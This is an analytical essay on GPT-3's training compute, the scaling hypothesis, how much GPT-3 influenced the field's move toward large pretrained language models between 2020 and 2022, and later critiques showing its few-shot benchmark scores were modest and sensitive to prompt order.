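Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second. That is about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by reinforcement learning, playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero appears on OpenAI's chart of the computing power used to train well-known systems, and *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the chart's estimate as 1,860 petaflop/s-days.

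A laboratory had already spent a similar amount of compute on AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, and this is good evidence that training GPT-3 was feasible. It is poor evidence about which method achieves more with the same compute, because the results were so different. AlphaGo Zero played Go better than any human and learned without human games, whereas GPT-3 was passable at many tasks after training on a large part of the web. Comparing the methods would require an agent trained on a similarly wide range of tasks with GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, and nobody had trained one.

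Gwern estimated that GPT-3 cost around $5 million to train and that models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million. Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020), posted on 28 July, relayed the argument that spending $1 billion or more on a GPT a hundred times larger was "entirely plausible right now", because Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and about as much again on capital investment.

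The figure is about right. Training a model a hundred times larger on the same amount of text takes a hundred times the computing power, which would cost $500 million at GPT-3's price. Adding as much text as Kaplan and colleagues advised would have raised the cost to more than $3 billion. A few companies could afford that, but whether it was worth the money depended on what they would gain from better prediction.

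### The pretraining thesis

Gwern calls his link between predicting text and general intelligence the pretraining thesis. People's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, and what the writer knows and wants, so a model can minimize its prediction error only if it captures all of these.

He describes the process in stages, measuring the error in bits per character. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A model that has learned nothing has an error of 8 bits, because it is guessing among the 256 possible values of a byte. Learning which letters are common lowers the error to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to occur together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2 the model can write a few in a row that sound human. He estimates the human error at about 0.7 bits.

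The later improvements are numerically tiny. In his sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that has not learned how pronouns work and picks "he" or "she" at random adds one bit of error. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only about 0.014 bits per character, even though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun.

Rarer mistakes, such as describing a character as alive and then as dead ten sentences later, add even less to the model's loss. Once a model has mastered spelling, grammar and common phrases, most of its remaining mistakes are of this kind. To avoid them, it has to keep track of facts, motives and consequences. Gwern concludes that reducing the loss by the last fractions of a bit requires the most intelligence.

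He admits the thesis had never convinced him. It reminded him of algorithms that can solve any problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. A perfect predictor might have to be intelligent, but training might never produce one. Perhaps reasoning leaves such a faint trace in text that a model would need more text than exists to learn it. The networks might be far too small, or of a kind that cannot form abstractions. Or a model might keep absorbing facts and phrases without ever learning to reason. He changed his mind when he saw GPT-3 work, because the method had apparently needed only more computing power and data than most people were willing to risk on it.

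His worry about facts and phrases deserved more weight than he gave it after GPT-3. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 per token, measured in natural logarithms, equals 2.5 bits. A token covers about four characters of English, so the loss was roughly 0.6 bits per character. That is close to his figure for people and at the bottom of the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 by having people guess upcoming letters. The comparison is rough, because GPT-3 and Shannon's volunteers were predicting different texts. Still, GPT-3 was close to chance on two of the three rounds of ANLI, which test only whether one statement follows from another.

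A model can evidently predict text as well as a person on average without reasoning like one, presumably because it has read so much that its better predictions of names, facts and stock phrases make up for worse predictions elsewhere. This does not refute the strict form of the thesis, which concerns a model that predicts every text as well as a person would. But the scaling curves measure only the average, so they could not show how close GPT-3 was to doing that.

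### What people found when they used it

In June, OpenAI began giving selected outsiders access to GPT-3 over the internet in a private beta, and in July their results spread quickly on Twitter. Synced (2020) reported on 4 August that use was free until the middle of the month, but that academics had to describe what they planned to do with it and join a waiting list. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and critic of the approach, had asked repeatedly but still had no access. Users with access had built an all-purpose spreadsheet function, a recipe creator, and tools that generated Google advertisements and wrote comedy sketches.

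The demonstrations covered tasks that the paper's benchmarks had not. Gwern had previously fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry, and he found that GPT-3 wrote better poems from a prompt alone. It could also produce puns and science fiction. Other users had it write working code from informal descriptions. This made the restriction to text seem less severe, since a model that writes text can in principle operate anything that a person can operate by typing commands.

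People with access to GPT-3 also found that some of its low scores came from the prompts. According to a comment under nostalgebraist's post, a user named Matt Brockman closed half the gap on WiC, the word-meaning test where GPT-3 had scored at chance, by rewriting the prompt, with no fine-tuning. If the comment meant the gap to the best fine-tuned system, the score rose from 49% to about 63%. A benchmark score was therefore a lower limit on what the model could do, and nobody knew how much better it could do.

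OpenAI intended customers to use the model by writing prompts, which surprised nostalgebraist more than anything else. He had assumed that few-shot prompting was a way to show off a model's properties, and that obviously nobody would adopt it for practical work. In his experience, spending a few days preparing labelled data for a specific problem gave better results than any method that skipped this step. He later wrote that the release of the service had "blindsided" him.

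People mostly shared GPT-3's successes, so their examples are a bad guide to how often it succeeded. The programmer Max Woolf judged 30 to 40% of the tweets he generated with GPT-3 funny enough to use, compared with 5 to 10% from GPT-2. Willison (2020) quoted these figures on 18 July, along with Woolf's conclusion that a failure rate of 60 to 70% made GPT-3 unsuitable for a commercial product. The figures reflect one person's sense of humour, but they account for failures as well as successes, and they support both the enthusiasm and the caution about GPT-3.

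Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that the hype about GPT-3 was "way too much" and that the model "still has serious weaknesses and sometimes makes very silly mistakes". He added that AI was going to change the world, so he was objecting to claims about GPT-3 rather than about where the work was heading. The Independent reported the tweet on 20 July, and Mind Matters (2020) reproduced it.

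The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar distinction on 30 July in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of short pieces that Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues published on the blog Daily Nous. He saw no major new technology in GPT-3, but he saw "hints of general intelligence". One example was its performance on letter puzzles he had known as a graduate student, such as "If abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to?" His former classmate Melanie Mitchell had spent years writing a program, Copycat, to solve them. GPT-3 did worse than Copycat but still gave reasonable answers, such as iijjll, without specific training, though the puzzles were decades old and its training text may have discussed them. GPT-3 could also play chess and Go, though not especially well.

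Chalmers was most interested in "a potential mindless path" to general intelligence, in which a system that only analyses the statistics of language acquires general abilities because good prediction requires them. This idea is close to the pretraining thesis, but Chalmers was more cautious. He expected limits in principle on tasks involving perception and action, and thought human-level AI was probably still decades away, though closer than before.

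### A better bet, or a replacement for agents

Chalmers did not think GPT-3 looked much like an agent, since it had no apparent goals beyond completing text. He suggested that it might be an engine inside many different agents, and that other mechanisms might make up for what a language model lacks in perception and action. On this view, pretraining supplies a component that agents need, but people still have to build the agents.

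Gwern expected much the same. He imagined an agent like MuZero whose "backbone" was a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3, trained on video, documents and robot data as well as text. MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learns its own model of a game and uses it to plan. Gwern's agent would practise on thousands of tasks at once, including programming. He borrowed an analogy from Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, that keeps reinforcement learning as a small part of the whole: learning from unlabelled data is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top.

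Much of his evidence for scaling came from trained agents. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of the video game CoinRun memorised those levels and did worse on others, but agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. He also cited Dactyl, a robot hand that adapted to each cube after training on widely varied simulations. If such results show that scale and variety produce general skills, they support scaling up agents as much as scaling up language models.

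The disagreement that mattered to him was about what was missing. He believed that OpenAI held the "strong" scaling hypothesis, on which a simple, flexible network becomes more intelligent as it gets larger and has more varied experience. He thought DeepMind held a "weak" one, on which researchers still had to discover the right algorithm for each part of a mind before they could scale that part up. Both views are compatible with experience that comes from text or from acting in a simulation.

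The case for starting with text was practical, because text already contained a variety of tasks. That was a good reason to pretrain first and add reinforcement learning afterwards. People who concluded that they could do without trained agents went further than the GPT-3 results supported, and further than Gwern had argued.

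## 2020 to 2022: who changed course, and how much GPT-3 had to do with it

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern wrote that GPT-3 was unlikely to lead many organisations to change their approach to research, let alone start an arms race, because the scaling hypothesis was so unpopular. But by 2022 several companies had trained language models larger than GPT-3, and some later accounts credit GPT-3 with changing the field's direction.

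The best evidence for that claim would be people saying at the time that GPT-3 had changed their minds or led them to start a project. Surveys with the right questions can show how widely researchers held an opinion. Explanations from years later are weaker evidence, because by then everyone knew that large language models had succeeded, and it was easy to remember GPT-3 as the turning point. What persuaded people also matters, because someone impressed by GPT-3's short stories, or by how closely its prediction error followed the forecast, was not necessarily responding to few-shot learning.

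### The first months

Gwern reported "remarkably little interest from researchers" when the paper came out in May 2020. On 26 October, he noted that no other laboratory had announced a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and was older than GPT-3. He left out mixture-of-experts models such as Google's GShard, which can have far more parameters but use only a small part of the network for each token. He has revised his essay since, but he dated this count.

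Gwern wanted people to take scaling seriously, so he may have exaggerated how little they did. The volunteers who founded EleutherAI to copy GPT-3 remembered the period the same way, though they were also enthusiasts and were writing a year later. In their jokey retrospective, *Year One*, "the entire ML world is unimpressed" by GPT-3 except for "one small group of indomitable nerds". The quiet ended that summer, when outsiders began posting what they had made with the model.

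Counting published models was also a slow way to detect a change of plan. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepMind spent 920 hours in November and December 2020 training Gopher, a dense model with 280 billion parameters. Training therefore began no more than about five weeks after Gwern's count, and preparing for it must have taken some time. DeepMind published nothing about the model until December 2021. Gwern had wondered whether DeepMind or Google might be secretly working on a rival, but he thought both lacked the vision. He was right that nobody had responded publicly, but probably wrong about DeepMind.

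The response was still much smaller than some people had forecast. In July 2020, Slashdot relayed an argument about an "AI overhang" by the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones, who expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months. Gopher had 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so it needed roughly 1.6 times the computing power. Rae and colleagues mention two other dense models of similar scale from 2021, Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion, about three times as many as GPT-3). A year and a half after the GPT-3 paper, several companies had matched or somewhat exceeded GPT-3's scale, but nobody had published a model close to 100 times larger.

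OpenAI's leaders already believed in scaling before the GPT-3 paper. In the summer of 2019, Ilya Sutskever said, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." In February 2020, three months before the paper, MIT Technology Review reported on a secret OpenAI project to train a system on images, text and other data with massive computing resources. The leadership considered this the most promising way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. An OpenAI team called Foresight also tested how far more data and computing power could improve existing algorithms.

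Some of this confidence came from trained agents. Wojciech Zaremba, another OpenAI co-founder, recalled that before the company built agents to play the video game Dota 2, some colleagues had thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end. Surprisingly, he said, existing methods worked extremely well at the right scale. (*The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes both men.) GPT-3 therefore supported a bet on scale that OpenAI had already made, partly because of its success with agents.

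### Researchers who said that GPT-3 had affected them

Irpan (2020), a machine-learning researcher more interested in robot control than in language, explained in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* on 18 August 2020 why he now expected AGI sooner. He defined AGI as a system that at least matches people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. In 2015 he had given it a 10% chance of arriving by 2045, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. He now moved the 10% date to 2035 and the 50% date to 2045, but kept the 90% date at 2070.

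Irpan wrote that he had already changed his estimates before people started experimenting with GPT-3, though the model prompted him to write the post and its results were better than he had expected. He also cited improvements in research tools and in methods of learning from unlabelled data, including several for images. He now attributed about 65% of progress towards AGI to computing power, up from 50%.

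His point about data matters for the choice between agents and pretraining. Larger models need more data, and if people have to label it, human labour eventually limits progress. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because someone has to define success and check that the agent is not exploiting a flaw in the definition. GPT-3's training text needed some filtering, but nobody had to check each passage.

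He was impressed, though, by how many tasks people could get GPT-3 to do by rewording the prompt, and most of all by demonstrations in which it wrote code. He thought OpenAI's Rubik's Cube paper read like a year spent discovering which features of the simulation to vary, and that quick code generation would make such methods more promising. But he never mentions the growing benefit from examples, which was the GPT-3 paper's newest finding. Many of the demonstrations that impressed him needed only a description of the task.

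Other people changed their minds after reading GPT-3's prose. A commenter on the LessWrong post *GPT-3 Fiction Samples* went from a 50% chance of human-level AGI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. That is a much bigger shift than Irpan's, but the commenter was anonymous and may not have worked in AI.

### The prize and its reviewers

The clearest early recognition of few-shot learning itself came in December 2020, when NeurIPS gave the GPT-3 paper one of its three best-paper awards. The conference received 9,467 submissions that year, according to its press release (NeurIPS, 2020). The award committee started with the 30 that had the best review scores, and one of its criteria was whether a paper might change how people think. According to the NeurIPS announcement of the winners, the committee chose the GPT-3 paper because it showed that a large enough language model could serve as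 a few-shot learner and achieve very competitive results without further training. The committee called this "a very surprising result" and expected it to have a substantial impact.

The four reviewers of the paper by Brown and colleagues were less united. One wanted it to win the best-paper award and called it novel and unforeseen that a large network could perform language tasks without fine-tuning. Another was impressed but pointed out that GPT-2 had used the same mechanism. A third thought that either the models were reasoning surprisingly well just by "crunching data", or the tests were too easy and needed replacing. The fourth found the improvements "not that surprising", given how much more data and computing power had gone into the model, and saw little scientific insight in them, but still thought the paper worth accepting.

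These reviews show what a few specialists thought before anyone knew what would follow, but they do not show anyone changing plans. One reviewer doubted that most researchers could act on the result, because only a few industrial laboratories had the resources to reproduce it.

### Projects that followed GPT-3

EleutherAI formed in July 2020 to build a version of GPT-3 that anyone could use and study. Most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. GPT-3 brought them into language modelling, but they had not been working on trained agents. They also did not want the dangers and flaws of such models to stay hidden inside companies, a motive unrelated to the scaling argument.

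EleutherAI's largest model by April 2022 had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's total. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that five examples in the prompt helped this model far more than they helped GPT-3 models of similar size. The comparison suggests that few-shot learning had become a standard thing to measure. But the paper attributes the surge of research on large language models to BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5 together.

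At DeepMind, Rae and colleagues cited GPT-3 prominently when explaining why they built Gopher. They wrote that earlier work had predicted gains from scale and that GPT-3 had realised them in practice. They also singled out its general abilities across language tasks, "notably when prompted with examples". Their explanation includes both scaling laws and few-shot learning but does not separate the influence of the two. Gopher's design suggests that GPT-3 served at least as a template, since both models trained on the same number of tokens and had a context window of 2,048 tokens.

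The explanation dates from a year after the training run, so it may be tidier than the original discussions. Rae and colleagues did not say when they decided to build Gopher, and DeepMind could have been planning a large language model before May 2020. The timing is consistent with GPT-3 having prompted the project, but also with GPT-3 having only made an existing plan bigger or easier to fund.

Universities responded by studying such models as a class. In August 2021, more than a hundred researchers at Stanford published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), which introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They wrote that AI was undergoing a paradigm shift and named BERT, DALL-E and GPT-3 as examples of foundation models. They credited GPT-3 specifically with in-context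 learning, an ability that "was neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

The second half of that description is too strong, since OpenAI had trained GPT-3 partly to test for this ability. Few people had anticipated how well it would work. Only a year after the paper, the ability was already being described as a complete surprise, although OpenAI had said in advance that it hoped to find it.

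### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

OpenAI's closure of its robotics team, the group behind the robot hand Dactyl, is the most direct case of a laboratory moving away from trained agents. Zaremba revealed the closure on a podcast in July 2021, but a spokesperson told VentureBeat that OpenAI had decided on it in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper.

Zaremba gave a shortage of data as the main reason. He said OpenAI could make enormous progress wherever it had access to data, and many fields were rich in it, but the lack of it was holding robotics back. When the company started the team, it had thought it could go very far with reinforcement learning and self-generated data. He now believed that pretraining gave models "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'" and might be followed by other techniques. He still believed in the team's approach and would have continued if OpenAI had been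 a robotics company, but he said some components were missing for a company trying to build AGI.

The spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying OpenAI had found that other approaches, "such as reinforcement learning with human feedback", led to faster progress in its reinforcement-learning research. In this method, people compare a model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. So OpenAI was giving up robots but would continue to use reinforcement learning on other problems.

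Neither man nor company gave GPT-3 or few-shot learning as the reason. Zaremba's remark about cheap "IQ points" surely owed something to GPT-3, which was OpenAI's most powerful pretrained model at the time of its decision. But he was describing a cheap way to acquire ability, which would have mattered just as much if OpenAI had planned to fine-tune every model afterwards. Irpan, who also cared about robots, had made a similar point about data two months before OpenAI's decision.

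Money may also have played a part. VentureBeat's reporter inferred this because robotics is expensive, several robotics companies had failed or changed hands, and OpenAI now had commercial obligations to Microsoft. Zaremba, however, presented the decision as a choice about the route to AGI.

When OpenAI began hiring for robotics again, Wodecki (2024) gave a simpler account in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown*, writing that the company had shifted its focus to generative AI "following the release of GPT-3". The order of events is right, and GPT-3 probably had some influence. But the wording suggests that GPT-3 caused the shift, which OpenAI did not claim in its 2021 statements.

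### What language researchers believed in 2022

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, about the field's main controversies. The survey ran in May and June 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper and months before the release of ChatGPT. It asked each person for an opinion and then for a guess at how many others shared it. The results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

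One statement came close to the scaling hypothesis, restricted to language. It supposed that researchers would have whatever computing power and data could come to exist this century. With those resources, it continued, scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17% agreed, even counting those who agreed weakly. On average, respondents had expected 47% to agree, and no other question in the survey produced such a large error. The percentages below leave out people who took no side:

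| Statement, in short | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| NLP should draw more on other sciences, such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% |

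The sample was not random. Americans made up 58% of it but only 35% of the field's professional association, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. The overrepresentation of Americans probably raised support for scaling slightly, because they were about twice as likely as Europeans to think that a text-only model could understand language, and people who thought so were more likely to believe in scaling. Researchers in industry made up only 22% of the sample, and a survey of the laboratories building the largest models might have given quite different answers. Still, if a majority of the field had agreed with the statement, only a very unusual sample would have shown 17% support.

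The claim was also strongly worded. Someone could believe that larger models were the most promising line of research and still reject the claim that existing techniques would solve *any* important problem. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale modelling was a significant step towards AGI. But that question gave both language modelling and reinforcement learning as examples, so the answers don't show which of the two people favoured. Nobody had run the survey before 2020, so it also can't show how many people had changed their minds.

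The survey by Michael and colleagues does rule out a general conversion to the strong view among published language researchers. Most of them thought the field was already paying too much attention to scale, and they overestimated how many of their colleagues held the strong view. Michael and colleagues suggested that public discussion of scaling might not reflect what the research community thought. If so, people who remember the whole field adopting the strong view after GPT-3 may be remembering its most vocal members.

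Researchers' practices had changed more than their beliefs. In the same survey, 82% expected industry to produce the most-cited research of the next ten years, and 74% thought private companies had too much influence. Respondents most worried about companies' influence also tended to think there was too much focus on scale. A researcher could therefore regret building on large pretrained models but do it because everyone else did.

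### Other causes of the turn

Much of the turn in language research came before GPT-3. Google introduced BERT in 2018. It learns by filling in missing words from the text on both sides, and researchers then fine-tune it for a particular task. Bommasani and colleagues placed a "sociological inflection point" around its arrival. Before 2019, pretraining language models was one speciality among many, and afterwards most of the field built on it. By 2021, Google's search engine was using BERT, and nearly all the best language systems were adaptations of a few pretrained models. Bommasani and colleagues listed BERT, RoBERTa, BART and T5 as examples, which researchers normally fine-tuned, but did not list GPT-3.

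Language researchers were already pretraining their models before GPT-3. GPT-3 gave them a reason to make the models much larger and a way to use them without fine-tuning. GPT-2 had already shown in 2019 that a model could be used without fine-tuning, but its scores were too low to convince many people.

Later developments that made large language models more useful owed different amounts to few-shot learning. In 2021 OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on billions of lines of public code to produce Codex, which GitHub used in Copilot, its code-suggestion tool for programmers. Rae and colleagues cited two other models from that year, FLAN and T0, which had been fine-tuned to follow instructions across many tasks and performed better on new tasks as a result. All three models depended on pretraining, but their developers went back to changing the weights. They might have built something similar even if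 examples in the prompt had not helped at all.

Chain-of-thought prompting, introduced in early 2022, is more closely connected to few-shot learning. It gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The original method was a few-shot prompt whose worked examples showed such steps. But DeepMind had already published Gopher by then, so the technique can explain only why interest in large models continued to grow.

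ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did more than any of these to bring language models to the general public. It came too late to explain Gopher, the Stanford report or the closing of the robotics team, as The Robot Report noted about the robotics team in 2024. But it probably explains some of GPT-3's reputation, since people who first noticed language models in 2022 went looking for their origins.

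Few-shot learning, in the broad sense of doing tasks from a prompt, had its clearest effect on how people used the models, and it deserves most of the credit for that part of the turn. By 2021, according to VentureBeat, tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 through OpenAI's prompt-based service, in more than 300 applications. Many of their prompts contained no examples, but the GPT-3 paper had shown that one set of weights could serve many purposes without retraining, and the service depended on that.

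Few-shot learning's effect on the building of larger models is harder to isolate. Because prediction error had fallen as models grew, laboratories expected a bigger model to predict text better, and the few-shot scores gave them a reason to want that improvement. Rae and colleagues mentioned both, and the award committee at NeurIPS stressed the few-shot scores. Few-shot learning seems to have been one of the main causes, although nobody can quantify its share.

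The evidence of GPT-3's influence is weakest for the shift away from trained agents. Irpan had revised his forecast before he saw what people were doing with GPT-3, and OpenAI cited data, cost and a different use of reinforcement learning when it explained why it closed its robotics team. Both favoured pretraining because text is plentiful and needs little human labour. GPT-3 made that advantage much easier to see, but few-shot learning was at most a small part of anyone's stated reasons at the time for giving up on agents.

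## 2020 to 2026: the objection that the few-shot scores were modest and hard to trust

The first detailed criticism of the few-shot results came within days of the GPT-3 paper. The blogger nostalgebraist, who called the new model "just a bigger GPT-2", had liked GPT-2's crude summaries and translations. Nobody had trained GPT-2 specifically for these tasks, so even a bad attempt showed how much it had learned from ordinary text. He complained that Brown and colleagues now wanted readers to admire the scores themselves, and that most of the scores were not very good.

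SuperGLUE was one of his examples. It is a set of eight language-understanding tests that researchers assembled after models had outgrown an easier set called GLUE. Brown and colleagues reported these averages:

| System | Labelled examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | About 125,000 in total | 69.0 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 32 in each prompt | 71.8 |
| Best fine-tuned system | The full training sets | 89.0 |

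GPT-3 was more than 500 times larger than BERT-Large, a model from 2018, and beat it on only four of the eight tests. But GPT-3 needed very few labelled examples. Brown and colleagues estimated that fewer than eight per task were enough to overtake BERT-Large, although they compared scores from two different sets of questions. GPT-3 also came second on the public leaderboard for COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. It scored 92.0%, against 94.8% for a fine-tuned T5.

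nostalgebraist had also looked for signs of learning as the prompt got longer. On SuperGLUE he saw a gain from the first example and "a pretty flat line" after it. Brown and colleagues read the same graph more generously. They pointed out that going from one example to eight helped GPT-3 about as much as half a million extra training examples had helped BERT. Both descriptions are accurate, because those extra examples had not helped BERT very much.

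His other complaint was that the smooth average hid what was happening on single tasks. The development-set scores of all eight models, each with 32 examples, bear him out:

| Parameters | COPA | RTE | WiC | Average of all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 67.0 | 52.3 | 49.8 | 50.1 |
| 350 million | 64.0 | 48.4 | 55.0 | 56.2 |
| 760 million | 72.0 | 46.9 | 53.0 | 56.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 77.0 | 50.9 | 53.0 | 60.0 |
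| 2.7 billion | 83.0 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 64.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 83.0 | 49.5 | 53.1 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 86.0 | 60.6 | 51.1 | 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 92.0 | 72.9 | 55.3 | 73.2 |

Guessing would get about half the answers right on each of the three tests shown. As model size increases, COPA scores improve fairly steadily, while scores on WiC, the word-meaning test, hardly change. Scores on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, stay near chance until the two largest models.

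dxu, the commenter who had pointed to flat curves that suddenly rose, asked how anyone could tell a task that had levelled off for good from one that had not started to rise yet. If a general ability were growing, dxu argued, a model might well master tasks one after another, in an order that people would not find natural. Arithmetic looks basic to a person and may not be basic to a language model. On this view the uneven curves were what one should expect to see.

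The reply is a good answer to the claim that a flat curve will stay flat, but it gives no reason to think that WiC in particular would ever improve. It is also hard to test, because a flat curve can be read as "not yet" and a rising one as confirmation. dxu had a similar complaint about nostalgebraist, who had made no predictions before seeing the results. nostalgebraist answered that he would have predicted higher scores and a continuing lead for fine-tuning. He had already seen GPT-2 do impressive things in everyday use, so when small models failed an artificial test, he suspected the test. He compared himself to a dog owner who reads a clumsy study proving that dogs feel empathy, and then has to argue with people who think he doubts that they do.

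nostalgebraist reviewed the post when LessWrong looked back at the best writing of 2020, and thought it "holds up well in hindsight". Matching BERT with 175 billion parameters still seemed to him "an underwhelming punchline", and if anything an argument against prompting. He thought the paper should have spent its pages on things that no earlier model could do. But he took back his gripe about the name GPT-3, and his remark that this was about the least interesting paper of its kind one could imagine. It was valuable to know what happened at such a scale, he now wrote, even if the answer was "nothing especially novel". He also admitted that he had treated the similarity of large and small models as settled when it was only his opinion.

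### Small models trained on the same few examples

BERT-Large had trained on thousands of labeled examples, so the SuperGLUE comparison could not show whether GPT-3 made good use of its 32 labeled examples. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) tested this by fine-tuning a model on equally few. The model was ALBERT, which has 223 million parameters and, like BERT, learns by filling in missing words.

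Pattern-exploiting training, or PET, turns each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. To test whether one sentence follows from another, for example, it puts both sentences into a short text with a gap and trains ALBERT to fill the gap with "yes", "no" or "maybe". Some wordings work better than others, and 32 examples are too few to find out which, so PET uses several wordings and fine-tunes a separate group of models on each. Together these models label up to 20,000 unlabelled examples, and a final classifier learns from those labels.

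PET averaged 74.0 on SuperGLUE, and a version that repeated the labelling over several rounds reached 75.4. GPT-3, 785 times larger, had scored 71.8.

The unlabelled examples were not necessary, though they look like an unfair advantage. On three of the tests, the group of models averaged 68.0 without them, against 66.6 for the final classifier, which used them, and 65.4 for GPT-3. The random choice of the 32 labelled examples made more difference. Two other draws gave 63.2 and 67.6, one below GPT-3 and one above, so it is safer to call the result a tie than a win.

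Schick and Schütze also compared the two ways of using examples in one small model, XLNet. On CommitmentBank (CB), another test of whether one statement follows from another, it got 88.7% right after fine-tuning with PET and 56.3% with the same 32 examples in the prompt. On RTE the figures were 60.4% and 49.5%. Fine-tuning got more out of the examples at this size. Brown and colleagues had found that small models gain little from examples in the prompt, so the gap might be narrower in a model as large as GPT-3.

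On WiC, PET did no better than GPT-3, scoring 50.7% where guessing gives 50%. Reading from left to right, which Brown and colleagues had blamed for GPT-3's result, cannot be the whole explanation, because PET's underlying model, ALBERT, can use the words on both sides of a gap and failed too. Perhaps 32 examples are too few for this task, however a model uses them.

These results are strong evidence that GPT-3's SuperGLUE scores did not require 175 billion parameters, but they have less bearing on the range of tasks GPT-3 could do. PET needed several hours of training on one graphics processor for SuperGLUE, where the tasks have short answers, and Schick and Schütze left open whether it would work for generating text. A PET classifier for film reviews cannot translate a sentence or write a news story. In 2020 there was little reason to prefer GPT-3 for one fixed classification task, but there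 might have been for fifty small and varied tasks.

### How the order of two examples moved a score by 37 points

Schick and Schütze wrote, citing correspondence with Brown and colleagues, that the exact choice of examples had little effect on GPT-3. Five months later, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) reported in *Calibrate Before Use* that it could have an enormous effect.

In one test, Zhao and colleagues prompted the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The prompt contained two labelled examples, a negative one that called a film "fairly lame" and a positive one about a quiet independent film. With the negative example first, the model classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly. Only swapping the order of the two examples lowered accuracy to 51.3%, about the same as tossing a coin. With four examples, accuracy could range from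 54.3% to 93.4% depending on their order.

Zhao and colleagues traced this to a few biases. The model tended to repeat the label that was most common in the prompt, and was even more likely to repeat the last one. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it labeled nearly 90% of reviews negative. With only one example, it often repeated that example's label, which explains why a single example sometimes lowered accuracy. It also tended to answer with words that are common in ordinary text. In a test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

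Such biases push all of a model's answers in the same direction, so they are fairly easy to correct. Zhao and colleagues kept the prompt and replaced the review to be judged with "N/A", which expresses no opinion. An unbiased model should find the two labels equally likely. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%. The correction divides every later probability by the matching figure for "N/A". Suppose that the model then gives a real review a 58% chance of being positive:

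Positive: 0.58 / 0.618 ≈ 0.94

Negative: 0.42 / 0.382 ≈ 1.10

The corrected answer is "Negative". Brown and colleagues' own correction measured the bias without the examples, so it could not remove any bias that the examples introduced.

For the full 175-billion-parameter model with four examples, the average accuracy over five random sets of examples was as follows, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

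| Test | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews: the topic of a news story | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| TREC: the type of a question | 60.2 ± 7.6 | 69.7 ± 1.4 |
| CB: does one statement follow from another? | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
| SST-2: film reviews | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| LAMA: facts | 62.0 ± 2.4 | 61.8 ± 2.9 |

The 25-point gain on AGNews came without any training or extra labels, so GPT-3 could evidently tell the topics apart much better than its uncorrected answers suggested. The unreliability of the scores therefore weakens the objection that they were modest, because some were too low and a modest score was poor evidence of modest ability.

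Readers of the GPT-3 paper could not see how much the scores varied from prompt to prompt. Brown and colleagues usually drew new examples for each question, so the published figures average over good and bad prompts. This is a sensible way to estimate typical performance, but a user who writes one prompt and keeps it may get better or worse results than the average.

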